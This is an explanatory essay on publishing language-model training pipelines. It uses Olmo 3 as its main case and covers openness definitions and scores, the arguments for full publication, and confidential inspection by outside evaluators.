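# Open training pipelines and the accountability of large language models

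## What a training pipeline contains and what it means to open one

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It predicts which token (a word or a piece of one) is likely to come next, adds it, and repeats. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers train a model by passing an enormous quantity of text through a network of numbers, called weights, while an automatic procedure gradually adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. The finished weights determine how the model responds, but a model has billions of them, and people cannot tell from looking at them why it gives a particular answer.

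A model's training pipeline is everything that turns raw data into the finished model: the collection and filtering of text, the stages of training, and the code and settings for each. The best-known developers keep all of this private. Others let anyone download the finished weights, and a few also publish the data and code. Supporters of full publication expect it to let outsiders find out why a model behaves as it does, change it, and hold its makers to account, meaning the makers would have to explain their conduct to someone able to impose consequences. Researchers and policymakers disagree about how much of this it achieves.

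### From web crawl to training text

Olmo 3 is a convenient example because its makers published almost every step of its training pipeline. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research non-profit in Seattle, released it in November 2025 in two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion weights. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe how they built it.

Most of the text came from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies large parts of the public web and gives the copies away. The team started with 252.6 billion web documents. Its software dropped pages from a blocklist of spam and adult sites, pages that were very short or very long, pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and anything that a language classifier did not identify as English. That left 38.8 billion documents, two thirds of them exact copies of others. The team then removed these, along with near-copies and boilerplate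 such as page footers, which left 9.7 billion documents, roughly 4% of the starting number.

Filters like these are editorial decisions. The team also trained a classifier to score the quality of every remaining page, using chatbot conversations, instruction data, and answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms as examples of good text. Pages that resemble these examples score well. To decide how much of each topic to include, the team trained many tiny models on different blends and looked for the blend that did best on a set of benchmarks (standard tests). The winning blend leaned heavily towards science, mathematics and software, and the highest-scoring pages could appear up to seven times. Ettinger and colleagues attribute a slight drop in general knowledge to this emphasis.

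The resulting text, Dolma 3 Mix, contains 5.9 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents. About 76% of it is web pages, 14% academic PDFs and 7% code, and most of the rest is mathematics.

Ai2 has put the mix online, together with the pool of 9 trillion tokens from which it drew, a small sample for people with less computing power, and the tools for filtering and deduplication. A reader can search for a particular document or website, count how much text deals with some subject, or run the filters again with different settings. The pool is easy to mistake for the training data. In a notice on *Dolma 3 Pool*, Ai2 warns that the pool is the stage before upsampling and mixing, and directs people who want the actual training data to the mix. Ettinger and colleagues mention in a footnote that the mix is itself a reconstruction of what the training run sampled. This hardly matters for searching,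 but it matters more to anyone who wants to prove that this text produced these weights.

### Training the base model

In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model is trained only to predict the next token. The 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 processed 5.5 trillion tokens in this stage, over about six weeks on up to 1,024 specialised chips. Ettinger and colleagues put the time from the start of training to the evaluation of the first finished 32-billion model at 56 days. At market prices for the chips, that would cost $2.75 million, excluding the earlier experiments.

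During the run the software saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at that moment, and Ai2 publishes them with the training logs. Researchers can use them to see when in training an ability or unwanted behavior first appears, or as starting points for new training. For example, a university group that wants to try a different final stage can start from Ai2's checkpoint and skip base training, which took over 90% of the computing.

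Mid-training follows, with a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of 100 billion tokens: mathematics, code, question-and-answer pairs, worked reasoning and the best of the web text. The team tested each candidate dataset by training briefly on an equal mix of it and ordinary web text, then comparing the result with training on web text alone. For mathematics, it considered 25 sources over 80 such trials. A further short stage on long documents then extended the text the model can handle at once from about 8,000 tokens to 65,000.

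Mid-training is also where test questions tend to leak into training data, which can inflate a model's scores. Ettinger and colleagues searched their data for benchmark questions and found complete test or validation sets inside existing public collections. After they removed these, scores fell on some benchmarks, stayed level on others, and rose on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

Outsiders can run the same kind of search only if a model's maker publishes the training data, not just the weights. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searched Olmo 3's training data for contamination that exact matching would miss. It converted a 1% sample of the pre-training and mid-training text, and all of the data for later stages, into a numerical form that allows comparison by meaning.

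### Turning it into an assistant

The base model continues text competently but does not behave like an assistant. Ai2 used post-training to make two assistants from it. Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly.

Post-training starts with example answers for the model to imitate. The team collected about 2.3 million of them for Think. Many of the questions came from other open projects, and other companies' models wrote most of the answers. The team then removed examples with unclear licences, unfinished reasoning or mentions of other AI developers, and examples whose reasoning contained too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values. Anyone who thinks the political filter is too broad or too narrow can read Ai2's filter scripts and the remaining examples. With most models, an outsider would not learn that such a filter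 existed.

The next stage, preference training, uses pairs of answers to the same question, one marked better and one worse. The usual method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. The Instruct set contains 259,922 questions, about a tenth of them on safety, and the Think set contains 200,000. Ai2 did not ask people which answers they preferred. For Think, it took the better answer from Alibaba's Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights and the worse one from a version with 0.6 billion, on the theory that a model learns from the difference between the two. Ai2 tested this on a development model with an average benchmark score of 70.3. Further training to imitate the better answers lowered the score to 64.5, while training on the pairs raised it to 72.9.

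Pairs like these also teach a habit their makers don't intend. Larger models write longer answers, so a model trained to prefer those answers learns to write long ones too. For Instruct, the team therefore kept only conversational pairs whose answers differed in length by no more than 100 tokens. A user who wonders why the assistant is brief can trace this to the filter, and a developer who dislikes the brevity can rebuild the set without the limit.

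The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to one question, a program or another language model scores each answer, and training favours those that scored above the group's average. For mathematics, the program compares the result with a known solution, and for code it runs tests. For open-ended conversation, the other language model gives a score between 0 and 1. The model learns from text it writes during the run, so what a developer can publish for this stage differs in kind from a text corpus. Ai2 publishes the questions (about 105,000 for Think and 172,000 for Instruct) and the training code, and its report includes the instructions given to the judging model.

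Ai2 also publishes the model after each of these stages, so readers can see at which stage its behaviour changed. The 32-billion-parameter Think model scored 64.8 on safety tests after training on example answers, 65.3 after preference training and 68.8 after reinforcement learning. Ai2 then continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days to make Olmo 3.1. The safety score rose to 83.6, while the score on a test of chat quality fell from 74.2 to 69.1.

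Training ends there, but what reaches a user also depends on the inference pipeline, which is everything between the finished model and its answer, including the host's software, hidden instructions, filters and tools. People who run Olmo 3 on their own computers control all of this, but people who use a model through someone else's website do not, and the training data won't show them what instructions the host has added. Some makers also publish part of this pipeline. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Swiss public model, includes the chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation.

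Some decisions leave little trace in any dataset. Ai2's staff chose the final versions partly through "vibe tests", asking each candidate questions and judging the answers by feel. For Instruct, they accepted lower scores on mathematics benchmarks after preference training because they preferred the shorter answers. The report records these choices, but readers cannot get the judgement behind them from it.

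### Text that other models wrote

Much of the published data is synthetic, meaning that another model wrote it. In Olmo 3's mid-training mix, the sources that Ettinger and colleagues label synthetic add up to about 57% of the tokens. Many of the models that wrote the data are closed. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote reasoning examples, GPT-4o mini turned Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions, and GPT-5 produced examples of web searching. Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1 wrote much of the reasoning that Olmo 3 Think learned to imitate. Their weights are public, but their training data is not.

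Licensing has a similar effect. The team wanted to use a promising mathematics dataset written with Meta's Llama models, but the licence carried extra restrictions, so they had Qwen3 write a new version from the same source pages and instructions.

A reader of Olmo 3's data can therefore see what these models wrote, and often the prompts that produced it, but not why they wrote it that way. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), a review of the security of transparent models, calls such a model an opaque component inside an otherwise open model. The problem goes beyond missing documentation if a model can inherit traits from text in which no human reader would notice them.

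### Closed, open-weight, fully open

Models are usually grouped into three degrees of openness. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, is available only as a service. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3, can be downloaded, so anyone with the hardware can run and modify it, but its maker does not fully publish the training data or the code. A fully open model is released with its weights, all or most of its training data, its training code, and documentation.

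Researchers disagree about what "all or most" should cover. Zingg and colleagues treat weights, data and pipeline separately, so a developer may open any of them without the others. They count data as open if the developer publishes a large part of it, and they accept a list of web addresses in place of the text if it is exact enough for someone to reconstruct most of the collection. They call such lists weaker, since pages change and disappear. They also find no consensus on which extras, such as checkpoints or logs, an open pipeline must include. Xu and colleagues add "open values" to weights, data, code and recipes by publishing the charter of principles that guided the later stages of Apertus's training.

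The sharpest dispute is over the term "open source". The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, issued a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires developers to release the weights and the code, but for the training data it requires only enough information for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The data rule is looser because a developer may be able to train on medical records or licensed books without being free to republish them. A strict rule would exclude such models, however candid their developers were.

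*The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness*, by the think tank Open Future, welcomes the definition as an essential step towards a shared understanding, but discusses the data provisions among its limitations. Zingg and colleagues consider the looser standard insufficient. The makers of the European Open Source AI Index argue for full access to training data in *Why open source generative AI must include full access to training data*.

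The critics have the stronger argument when the aim is inspection. Readers can learn from a description that a corpus contains 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly web pages, but a novelist cannot use it to find out whether her book is among them, and a researcher cannot use it to discover that a test set has leaked in. A good description may be enough to rebuild a similar model, but in practice developers seldom provide even that. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable "open" releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative asks for.

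### Scoring openness

No single line separates open models from closed ones, so several groups grade models on how open they are. The European Open Source AI Index, a non-profit project at Radboud University in the Netherlands, uses twelve criteria. Five cover whether the training code, data and weights are available, with the data and weights judged separately for the base model and for the version that users talk to. Six cover documentation, including a scientific paper, a datasheet and a model card (a short standard description of a model). The last covers the licence. The index grew out of an earlier project, Opening Up ChatGPT, which gave each criterion one point if open, half a point if partly open and nothing if closed, then ranked systems by their totals.

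Base data and later data are judged separately because developers often publish the fine-tuning data while keeping the base model's data proprietary, as Blankvoort (2026) points out in *Assessing data transparency*. Ai2's Tülu 3, for example, comes with open post-training data, but its largest version is built on Meta's Llama 3.1, whose pre-training text Meta has not released.

A plain total has a weakness: a preprint and a model card count for as much as the two data criteria together. Writing for the index, Kalra (2025) concedes in *Weighting Openness Criteria Across Different AI Domains* that a lawyer, a security expert and a musician will care about different things. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gives data more weight. Under its *Openness Index Methodology*, a developer earns 0 for little or no disclosure about data, 1 for some detail about sources, 2 for the full mix and a substantial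 share of the data, and 3 for everything, with a separate mark for the licence. Artificial Analysis (2025) does not treat the top score as right for every developer, because competition, safety or regulation may justify withholding something.

### The fully open models and how good they are

Fully open models began as research tools. EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, released the Pythia models in 2023 so that researchers could study how abilities develop during training, and the LLM360 project released models with public data and checkpoints later that year. Ai2 also published Dolma, a corpus of three trillion tokens, in 2023, and followed it in 2024 with the first OLMo models, each with more than 500 checkpoints. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini et al., 2025) describes OLMo 2, which has thousands of checkpoints. Small research suites still appear. On 30 November 2026 Ai2 released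 Olmicro, five models of 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, so that researchers could study current designs as they had used Pythia to study those of 2023.

Larger and more usable models have joined them. The table lists the main ones as of December 2026, and its last column gives what their makers declare.

| Model | Maker | Released | Weights | Withheld or qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 and 3.1 | Ai2, United States | November and December 2025 | 7 and 32 billion | Nothing declared; training mix is a reconstruction |
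| Apertus 1.5 | ETH Zürich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS | October 2026 | 8 and 70 billion | Nothing declared; users must accept a use policy to download |
| K2 Horizon | IFM, Abu Dhabi | September 2026 | Six models, up to 375 billion | Nothing declared |
| Marin | Stanford-led project | 2025 | 8 and 32 billion | Nothing declared |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | July 2025 | 3 billion | Nothing declared |
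| Instella-MoE | AMD | September 2026 | 16 billion, of which 2.8 billion active per token | Nothing declared; pre-training text comes from existing open corpora |
| Nemotron 3 | NVIDIA | From December 2025 | About 30 billion and up | Part of the training data |

Nemotron 3 is a borderline case under this definition because NVIDIA publishes a great deal of data but withholds what it has no right to redistribute.

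Fully open models now perform respectably against open-weight models of the same size. Olmo 3.1 Think scored 78 on the 2025 questions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, where Qwen 3 of the same size scored 71. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, Olmo scored 57 and Qwen 67. Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on about six times as much text. Among small models, *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Instella-MoE averaged 73.2 on the report's tests, ahead of Olmo 3 7B (72.0) and recent open-weight models from Google (70.5) and Alibaba (69.7).

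Open models compare less well among the best models, which are much larger. In September 2026 Mozilla put the strongest open-weight model three points behind the leading closed model on a widely used index of ability, and estimated that open-weight models usually lag by about four months. Fully open models are further behind. Eric Xing, the founder of IFM, told Reuters that he wanted K2 Horizon to show that openness and competitive performance can go together, but a month later Xu and colleagues still found that fully open models trail their open-weight peers.

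Nobody seems to track this second gap in months, and the makers mostly compare their models with others of similar size. Olmo 3.1 Think roughly matched Qwen 3 32B about eight months after Alibaba released it. Adding the four months by which open-weight models trail closed ones gives a lag of about a year, probably more, since neither of those two models was the largest of its day. K2 Horizon may have narrowed the lag. Either way, most of what outsiders have learned from complete pipelines comes from models smaller and weaker than the ones most people use, and these may not show some behaviour of the larger systems.

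## The case for publishing the whole pipeline

Publishing a training pipeline takes work and shows competitors how a developer built its model. Advocates of publishing include Ai2, the Swiss AI Initiative (which makes Apertus), the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) in Abu Dhabi, Mozilla, and the machine-learning researcher Benjamin Recht. They defend it on four grounds: science, legal compliance, self-reliance, and a wider distribution of power. Some of their arguments require making the training data public, while others require only public weights or an auditor who can see the data.

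### Scientific claims that need the data

Ai2 makes the argument from science in *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026). It holds that trust comes from letting independent researchers examine the evidence, and that a model's outputs are too little evidence. Eric Xing of IFM appeals to ordinary scientific practice, in which others see the data, repeat the method and improve on the result. The technology site tbreak quotes him: "Open source is much more than open weights." The argument runs as follows:

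1. Researchers can justify a claim about a model only if they can rule out other explanations of what it did.
2. For some claims, the other explanations concern what the model saw in training.
3. Researchers cannot rule those out without the training data, and sometimes the checkpoints.
4. So when a developer withholds this material, outsiders cannot justify those claims.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) sorts research claims by the access they require and identifies three problems with closed models. First, a company can change the model behind a name. On a test of recognising prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 moved by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the work. Second, users see only the output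 of a whole inference pipeline and cannot tell whether the model, a hidden instruction or a filter produced it. Third, closed services return text, while many tests need the probabilities behind it. For example, a researcher testing a model's grasp of the physical world might compare how likely it rates leaves and water as stuffing for an old sweater used as a pillow. The model's top answer may be neither, so the researcher needs the probabilities of both.

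| Claim | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Some system can do this task | Enough | Enough |
| This solution is correct, and others can check it | Enough | Enough |
| This model scores so well on a test | Only if the version stays fixed | Enough |
| This model beats that one | Only if researchers can also separate the model from the system around it | Enough |
| This is why the model behaves so (from its outputs) | Only if the provider also supplies the missing information | Enough |
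| This is why the model behaves so (from its internal workings) | Not enough | Sometimes; may need data or training code |

The framework depends mostly on access to the weights, so it is weak support for full publication. The same is true of the advice to sociologists in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026). The paper recommends starting with small open models because replicating a finding means running the same task again, and a saved copy of the weights is enough for that.

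But the table understates the need for data. Michaelov and colleagues add that test questions may have leaked into the training data, which users of an open-weight model cannot search. The problem therefore affects claims about test scores, the most common claims made about models. Questions about how the training data affected a model are harder still. Answering them often requires some combination of the data, checkpoints and gradients (the adjustments that training made to the weights), and several runs from different random starting points would make the answers stronger.

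Ai2 cites studies that it believes only a fully open model made possible. Researchers at Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased benchmark questions can inflate apparent progress. Others tested whether the knowledge cutoff a model gives matches the text it learned from. Both studies clearly needed the training corpus. A third, on demographic bias in medical uses, needed it less, because researchers can measure bias in any model they can run, but they need the training text to connect the bias to it.

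IFM's release also lets researchers compare model sizes and designs without differences in training data confounding the results. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by IFM's K2 team, reports that four of the six models share one corpus of 22 trillion tokens and one recipe, and that two pairs of them were trained on identical batches of data. The team lists 380 checkpoints and 21.6 terabytes of training data, which became available some time after the models. When MBZUAI (2026), the university that houses IFM, announced the models in September, an IFM director said developers could "verify every claim we make along the way". IFM's web page for a version of the largest model, *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, still listed the data, the training code and the intermediate checkpoints as coming later.

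Ai2 also made a more ambitious claim when it announced Olmo 3, telling users that tracing answers back to the training data would let them see "not only what the model is doing, but why" (quoted by the software developer Simon Willison). Whether tracing tools can do this is an empirical question, and the scientific argument is much stronger if they can.

### Checking that a developer obeyed the rules

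The argument from compliance concerns what developers were allowed to use:

1. Laws, licences and developers' own promises limit the text on which they may train.
2. Whether a developer respected the limits is a fact about the data, and outsiders can rarely establish it from the weights.
3. A developer's own assurance is not a check.
4. So outsiders can check compliance only if they can see the data.

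Apertus is the best illustration because Xu and colleagues publish both their rules and the cases in which they could not apply them. Many website owners use a robots.txt file to tell automated crawlers which pages to leave alone. The Apertus team applies these files retroactively, so if an owner opts out this year, the team also drops copies of the page from earlier crawls. It removes personal information from the text. It also reviews the licence of each source and excludes material whose licence limits it to research or non-commercial use or requires derived works to carry the same terms. For mixed medical and satellite-image collections, it approves each component dataset separately rather than relying on the collection's overall licence. A public spreadsheet records the versions, licences and decisions.

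An outsider with these records can question a choice that a phrase like "we respect opt-outs" would hide. For MINT-1T, a collection of web pages with images, the team had a database of robots.txt files that covered only some websites. Keeping only the sites in that database would have discarded about 96% of the collection. The team instead excluded only the sites known to have opted out, as it does for its text data, which removes about 2%. This rule treats sites missing from the database as having given permission. A publisher may think that is wrong, but can see from the records that the team did it. The team also records that it could not filter some image datasets by website at all, because they keep only the address of a hosting service.

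Apertus's training method makes access to its training data more important. To respect copyright, the developers exclude a random selection of tokens when adjusting the model's weights, so that it does not memorize passages. When a model reproduces passages from a novel, the novelist has evidence that the developer trained on it. If Apertus's method works, the novelist loses that evidence and has to check the training data instead.

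However, the argument shows only that somebody outside the company must see the data. A regulator with confidential access could run the same checks without the data being published. Supporters of publication can reply that millions of people hold the relevant rights, and that a photographer will recognise her own pictures where an inspector would not. This reply is plausible for licences and opt-outs but weaker for personal data, because publishing a corpus so that people can find their phone numbers in it also reveals the numbers to everyone else.

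### Adapting a model to a language or a country

Mozilla introduces its survey of open AI with a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. It puts this beside the Swiss national model and a crop-disease tool for farmers in East Africa, and says of the people behind all three that "They own it, and that is the whole idea." Spelled out, the argument is this:

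1. Companies neglect some languages and needs because too few customers would pay.
2. Communities and states can meet these needs themselves by training an existing model further.
3. They can do this better, and without anyone's continuing permission, if they have the model's data and code as well as its weights.
4. So full publication gives them a control that renting a model, or downloading only its weights, does not.

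The case for publishing data rests on the third premise. *Jais 3* (2026) provides the best support for it. In that paper, IFM and the companies Cerebras and Inception42 describe how all six K2 Horizon models were adapted to Arabic. A model trained on a new language tends to forget what it learned earlier. To limit this, the team mixed in a fixed share of K2 Horizon's own mid-training data at every stage. The models' average scores on Arabic tests rose by 9 to 35 points. The team says others can repeat or extend the work because every part of the starting point is public.

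That is a weaker test than it looks, because IFM made both families of models and would have had the data even if it had published nothing. The K2 team offers its pre-training data for download, but for the later stages it offers pipelines for regenerating the data. The replay used mid-training data, so outsiders would have to regenerate it first and would probably get similar text, not the same text. Open weights can also help a community a great deal. An earlier project adapted Meta's Llama 2 to Arabic without Meta's training data, and the Jais team reports that it made substantial gains while preserving or improving the model's English overall. To measure how much the data adds, someone would have to adapt one base model twice, once with its original data and once with ordinary substitute text.

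The Māori example does not quite support full publication either. The broadcaster chose a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. It argues for owning the data, and full publication could take some of that ownership away.

### Spreading power now held by a few firms

Ai2 notes that universities, non-profit institutes and small laboratories cannot build leading models from scratch. If the companies that build them keep their data and methods private, fewer teams can experiment, and a few companies set the field's direction. Ai2 concludes that publishing the pipeline spreads that influence by letting more people take part. Xu and colleagues make a similar argument about users. They regard language models as infrastructure that public institutions should build openly, so that countries need not depend on a few providers.

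Recht adds a moral argument. Language models are built from the collective work of people who wrote encyclopedia articles, forum posts and code, mostly without pay, and he thinks it unjust for companies to turn this work into private property. This argument could justify publication even if no outsider ever found anything useful in the data, and it does not depend on how well tracing works or who has the chips. But it will not persuade anyone who thinks that learning from public text creates no debt to its writers.

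### The July 2026 open letter and Recht's answer

Most of the industry's support for openness covers only the weights. On 24 July 2026, the day Ai2 published its essay, Nvidia and 24 other companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Mozilla, signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions". At the time, the Trump administration was weighing sanctions on Chinese makers of open models over alleged theft of American technology (AsiaOne, 2026). Microsoft's list of signatories, dated 3 August, has more than 270 names, including OpenAI and Google but not Ai2.

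The signatories claim that downloadable weights let a broad community examine models, find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. They also claim that such weights increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They ask the government to invest in shared datasets, but they do not ask developers to publish their own.

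Michaelov and colleagues' framework supports much of this. Anyone with the weights can test a model's behaviour, compare it with others and study its internal workings. The letter's analogy with open-source software is weaker. Programmers trust open-source software partly because they can read the source code, but a file of weights is more like the finished program. Outsiders can run, probe and modify it, but they cannot tell from it why its makers built it that way. *Open Weight Models Aren't Enough*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports the same objection from the institute's James Landay, who says companies would have to hand over the training data before outsiders could test, reproduce or challenge their work.

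Recht answered the letter the following Monday on his blog, argmin. In *Public Intelligence* he welcomed it and asked its signatories to go further, to "open source and open corpus". Building a good model, he writes, takes people, computing power and data. He thinks there are enough people, and that a consortium of companies could supply the computing power at little cost to each, since Chinese developers have arguably trained strong models for under ten million dollars. He considers data the hard part. Companies defend their use of copyrighted books and websites as "fair use", the exception in American law that allows some copying without permission. Recht proposes giving everyone fair-use access to the same material. In a follow-up, *Open and Shut*, his standard is a model that any team could rebuild with the corpus, software and computing power. He praises Olmo as an example and is willing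 to overlook the closed models that wrote some of its data.

The closed developers gave more guarded replies. According to Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China*, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expressed broad support for open models, but Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that such models could be misused in cyber or biological attacks.

The Apertus team leaves pages out of its open corpus if their owners have opted out, but Recht wants open developers to have whatever the companies had, which he notes included pirated libraries. He accepts that this would require rethinking copyright and what society owes writers. Until that happens, developers who publish lawfully will have less to train on than those who publish nothing, which may be one reason fully open models trail the rest.

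### Chips, staff and data centres

A government with a complete training pipeline still needs chips, a data centre and engineers who understand the pipeline. Stoltz and colleagues cite estimates that Nvidia has over 90% of the market for graphics processors, the chips that most models run on, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has roughly 70% of the chip market. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a key technology for making the chips. In a Mozilla survey of 1,411 developers, the most common complaint about open models was high infrastructure or computing costs, at 27%. Even IFM, which presents K2 Horizon as the work of a national institution, offers it through Amazon's cloud service, among others.

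The objection is right that publication cannot make a country self-sufficient, and publication does not help with chips. But it does reduce what the country needs, because its engineers can start from a published checkpoint. Training the first version of Apertus's larger model took 15 trillion tokens, and the update took about 2 trillion more. Publication also helps with staff, because engineers can learn from a complete recipe. Xu and colleagues count training the next generation among their aims.

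Publishing the whole pipeline also removes one kind of dependence on the supplier. The supplier of a closed model can raise its price, change the model or cut off a country entirely, but nobody can take back a pipeline that others have already copied. The signatories of the July letter list this irreversibility as a risk, although it is a large part of the attraction for a government worried about being cut off.

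### What has to be true

The four arguments rest on factual claims that supporters often take for granted:

- **Outsiders can learn things from the data that they could not learn from the weights.** Searching for leaked test questions already meets this standard. Explaining why a model gave a particular answer is much harder, and most of the scientific ambition depends on it.
- **Having the pipeline makes a model easier to correct or adapt.** If further training on the weights works about as well, the argument from self-reliance supports publishing only the weights.
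- **The published data really did produce the published model.** The compliance argument collapses without this, because a developer could publish a clean corpus after training on a dirty one.
- **What people learn from fully open models applies to the larger closed ones.**
- **Attackers do not gain more from the extra material than defenders do.** The July signatories argue this only for weights, and a public corpus and its code give attackers more to study.
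- **Somebody acts on what outsiders find.** A publisher who discovers its articles in a corpus still needs a court, a regulator or an embarrassed developer before anything changes.

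## The case for showing the pipeline only to chosen inspectors

Drug companies tell regulators exactly how they manufacture a medicine, and the regulators keep the details secret. Some AI developers and lawmakers want a similar arrangement for language models. Under confidential inspection, chosen auditors, evaluators or regulators get access to a model's internals or its maker's records, and the public sees at most their conclusions.

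The reasoning in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) is typical. The company, which makes Claude, wants to answer publicly for its decisions. But some of the relevant information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. So Anthropic shows this information to outsiders, who publish evidence and conclusions about the risks.

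Restricted inspection is an alternative to publication only as a way of checking on developers. It doesn't help a community that wants to adapt a model to its own language, or a student who wants to learn how training works.

### Why a developer might refuse to publish

Nobody can take back a released model, as the signatories of the July letter concede. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls this a defining feature of the problem. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open weights itself. After release, a developer cannot see who uses the model or trace misuse. Users can strip out its safety training, and later fixes reach only those who choose to install them. A company or regulator can, however, widen or withdraw an inspector's access at any time.

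The argument that publication helps attackers is strongest for the weights of the most capable models. A corpus of web pages cannot carry out a cyberattack. It might help someone plan one against the model, but whether such material helps attackers more than defenders is a separate dispute. Publishing a corpus more often harms the people whose details it contains, because those details stay in every copy.

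The commercial reason for limiting access is to protect trade secrets, which have legal protection only while their owner keeps them secret. Much of a training pipeline's value is the knowledge of what failed. Ai2 ran 80 trials to choose the mathematics data for Olmo 3, and any competitor can now skip them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a safety reason. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that revealing what speeds up Anthropic's research would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Someone who thinks AI is already moving too fast should take this argument seriously. But it also suits Anthropic's commercial interests, and outsiders cannot tell which reason explains a particular omission.

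A developer may be allowed to train on private data, such as medical records, but not to republish it. An inspector could examine the records on the company's own machines and report whether the patients had consented. This is a good argument in principle, but it remains hypothetical for now because even the outside inspectors with the most access at Anthropic do not see customer data.

### What an inspector can learn that a reader cannot

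Even the most open developers usually publish after the work is over, and they publish only what somebody wrote down. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes inspectors, called embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, observe models during training, follow the decisions about how to build and deploy them, and talk to employees. An inspector could ask Ai2's staff why a candidate model felt better in their "vibe tests", which a reader of the Olmo 3 report cannot do. Inspectors can also examine unreleased models that a company uses internally.

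A crowd still has the advantage of looking for things a small team would not think of. Six experts with access to everything could miss a bias in a language none of them speaks.

### Amodei's position in July 2026

The industry's July letter in defence of open weights followed the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that rivalled the best American ones. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Anthropic's refusal to sign the letter led some people, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, to accuse the company of trying to hobble Chinese competitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post on the company's website.

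He writes that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and calls such models a public good when they lack dangerous capabilities. His greatest fear is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the United States has, and he thinks that danger is the same whether or not the public can download those models. He also fears that people will use models for cyber or biological attacks. He thinks open-weights models may be riskier than closed ones in this respect, because developers can hardly apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and cannot withdraw them. But he sees no point in forbidding American businesses to use open-weights models, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

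Amodei instead wants mandatory testing, before release, of all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. The tests would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks (alignment meaning whether a model pursues the aims its makers intended). He welcomes proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. He thinks testing has to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He also supports tighter controls on chip exports and action against companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones.

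He disagrees with the letter on two factual claims. He doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he suspects it helps attackers more, because they might weaponise a virus quickly while a defence takes years to roll out. He wants tests to settle such questions.

The position is more moderate than its critics suggest, since it would let a developer publish the whole pipeline of a model that passed. But it has two problems. First, critics told Axios, in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), that safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. An exemption for weak models would meet this objection for universities but not for a rival near the frontier. Second, the same test result means different things for open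 and closed releases. Tse and colleagues argue that thresholds should be stricter for open weights, because a closed model's maker can still monitor and restrict its use after release. Open and closed models would then take the same tests but face different limits.

A regulator who tests only the finished model also learns little about how the company made it. In a September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting access so that they could assess its "training pipelines and processes" as well as its finished models.

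### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving inside access to METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced models. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, describes the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may not see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can insist on redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted material.

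According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the reason for the restriction on architecture is that the evaluators may also work for other companies, and Anthropic fears leaks. This is awkward because experience across several laboratories is part of what makes an inspector good.

Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

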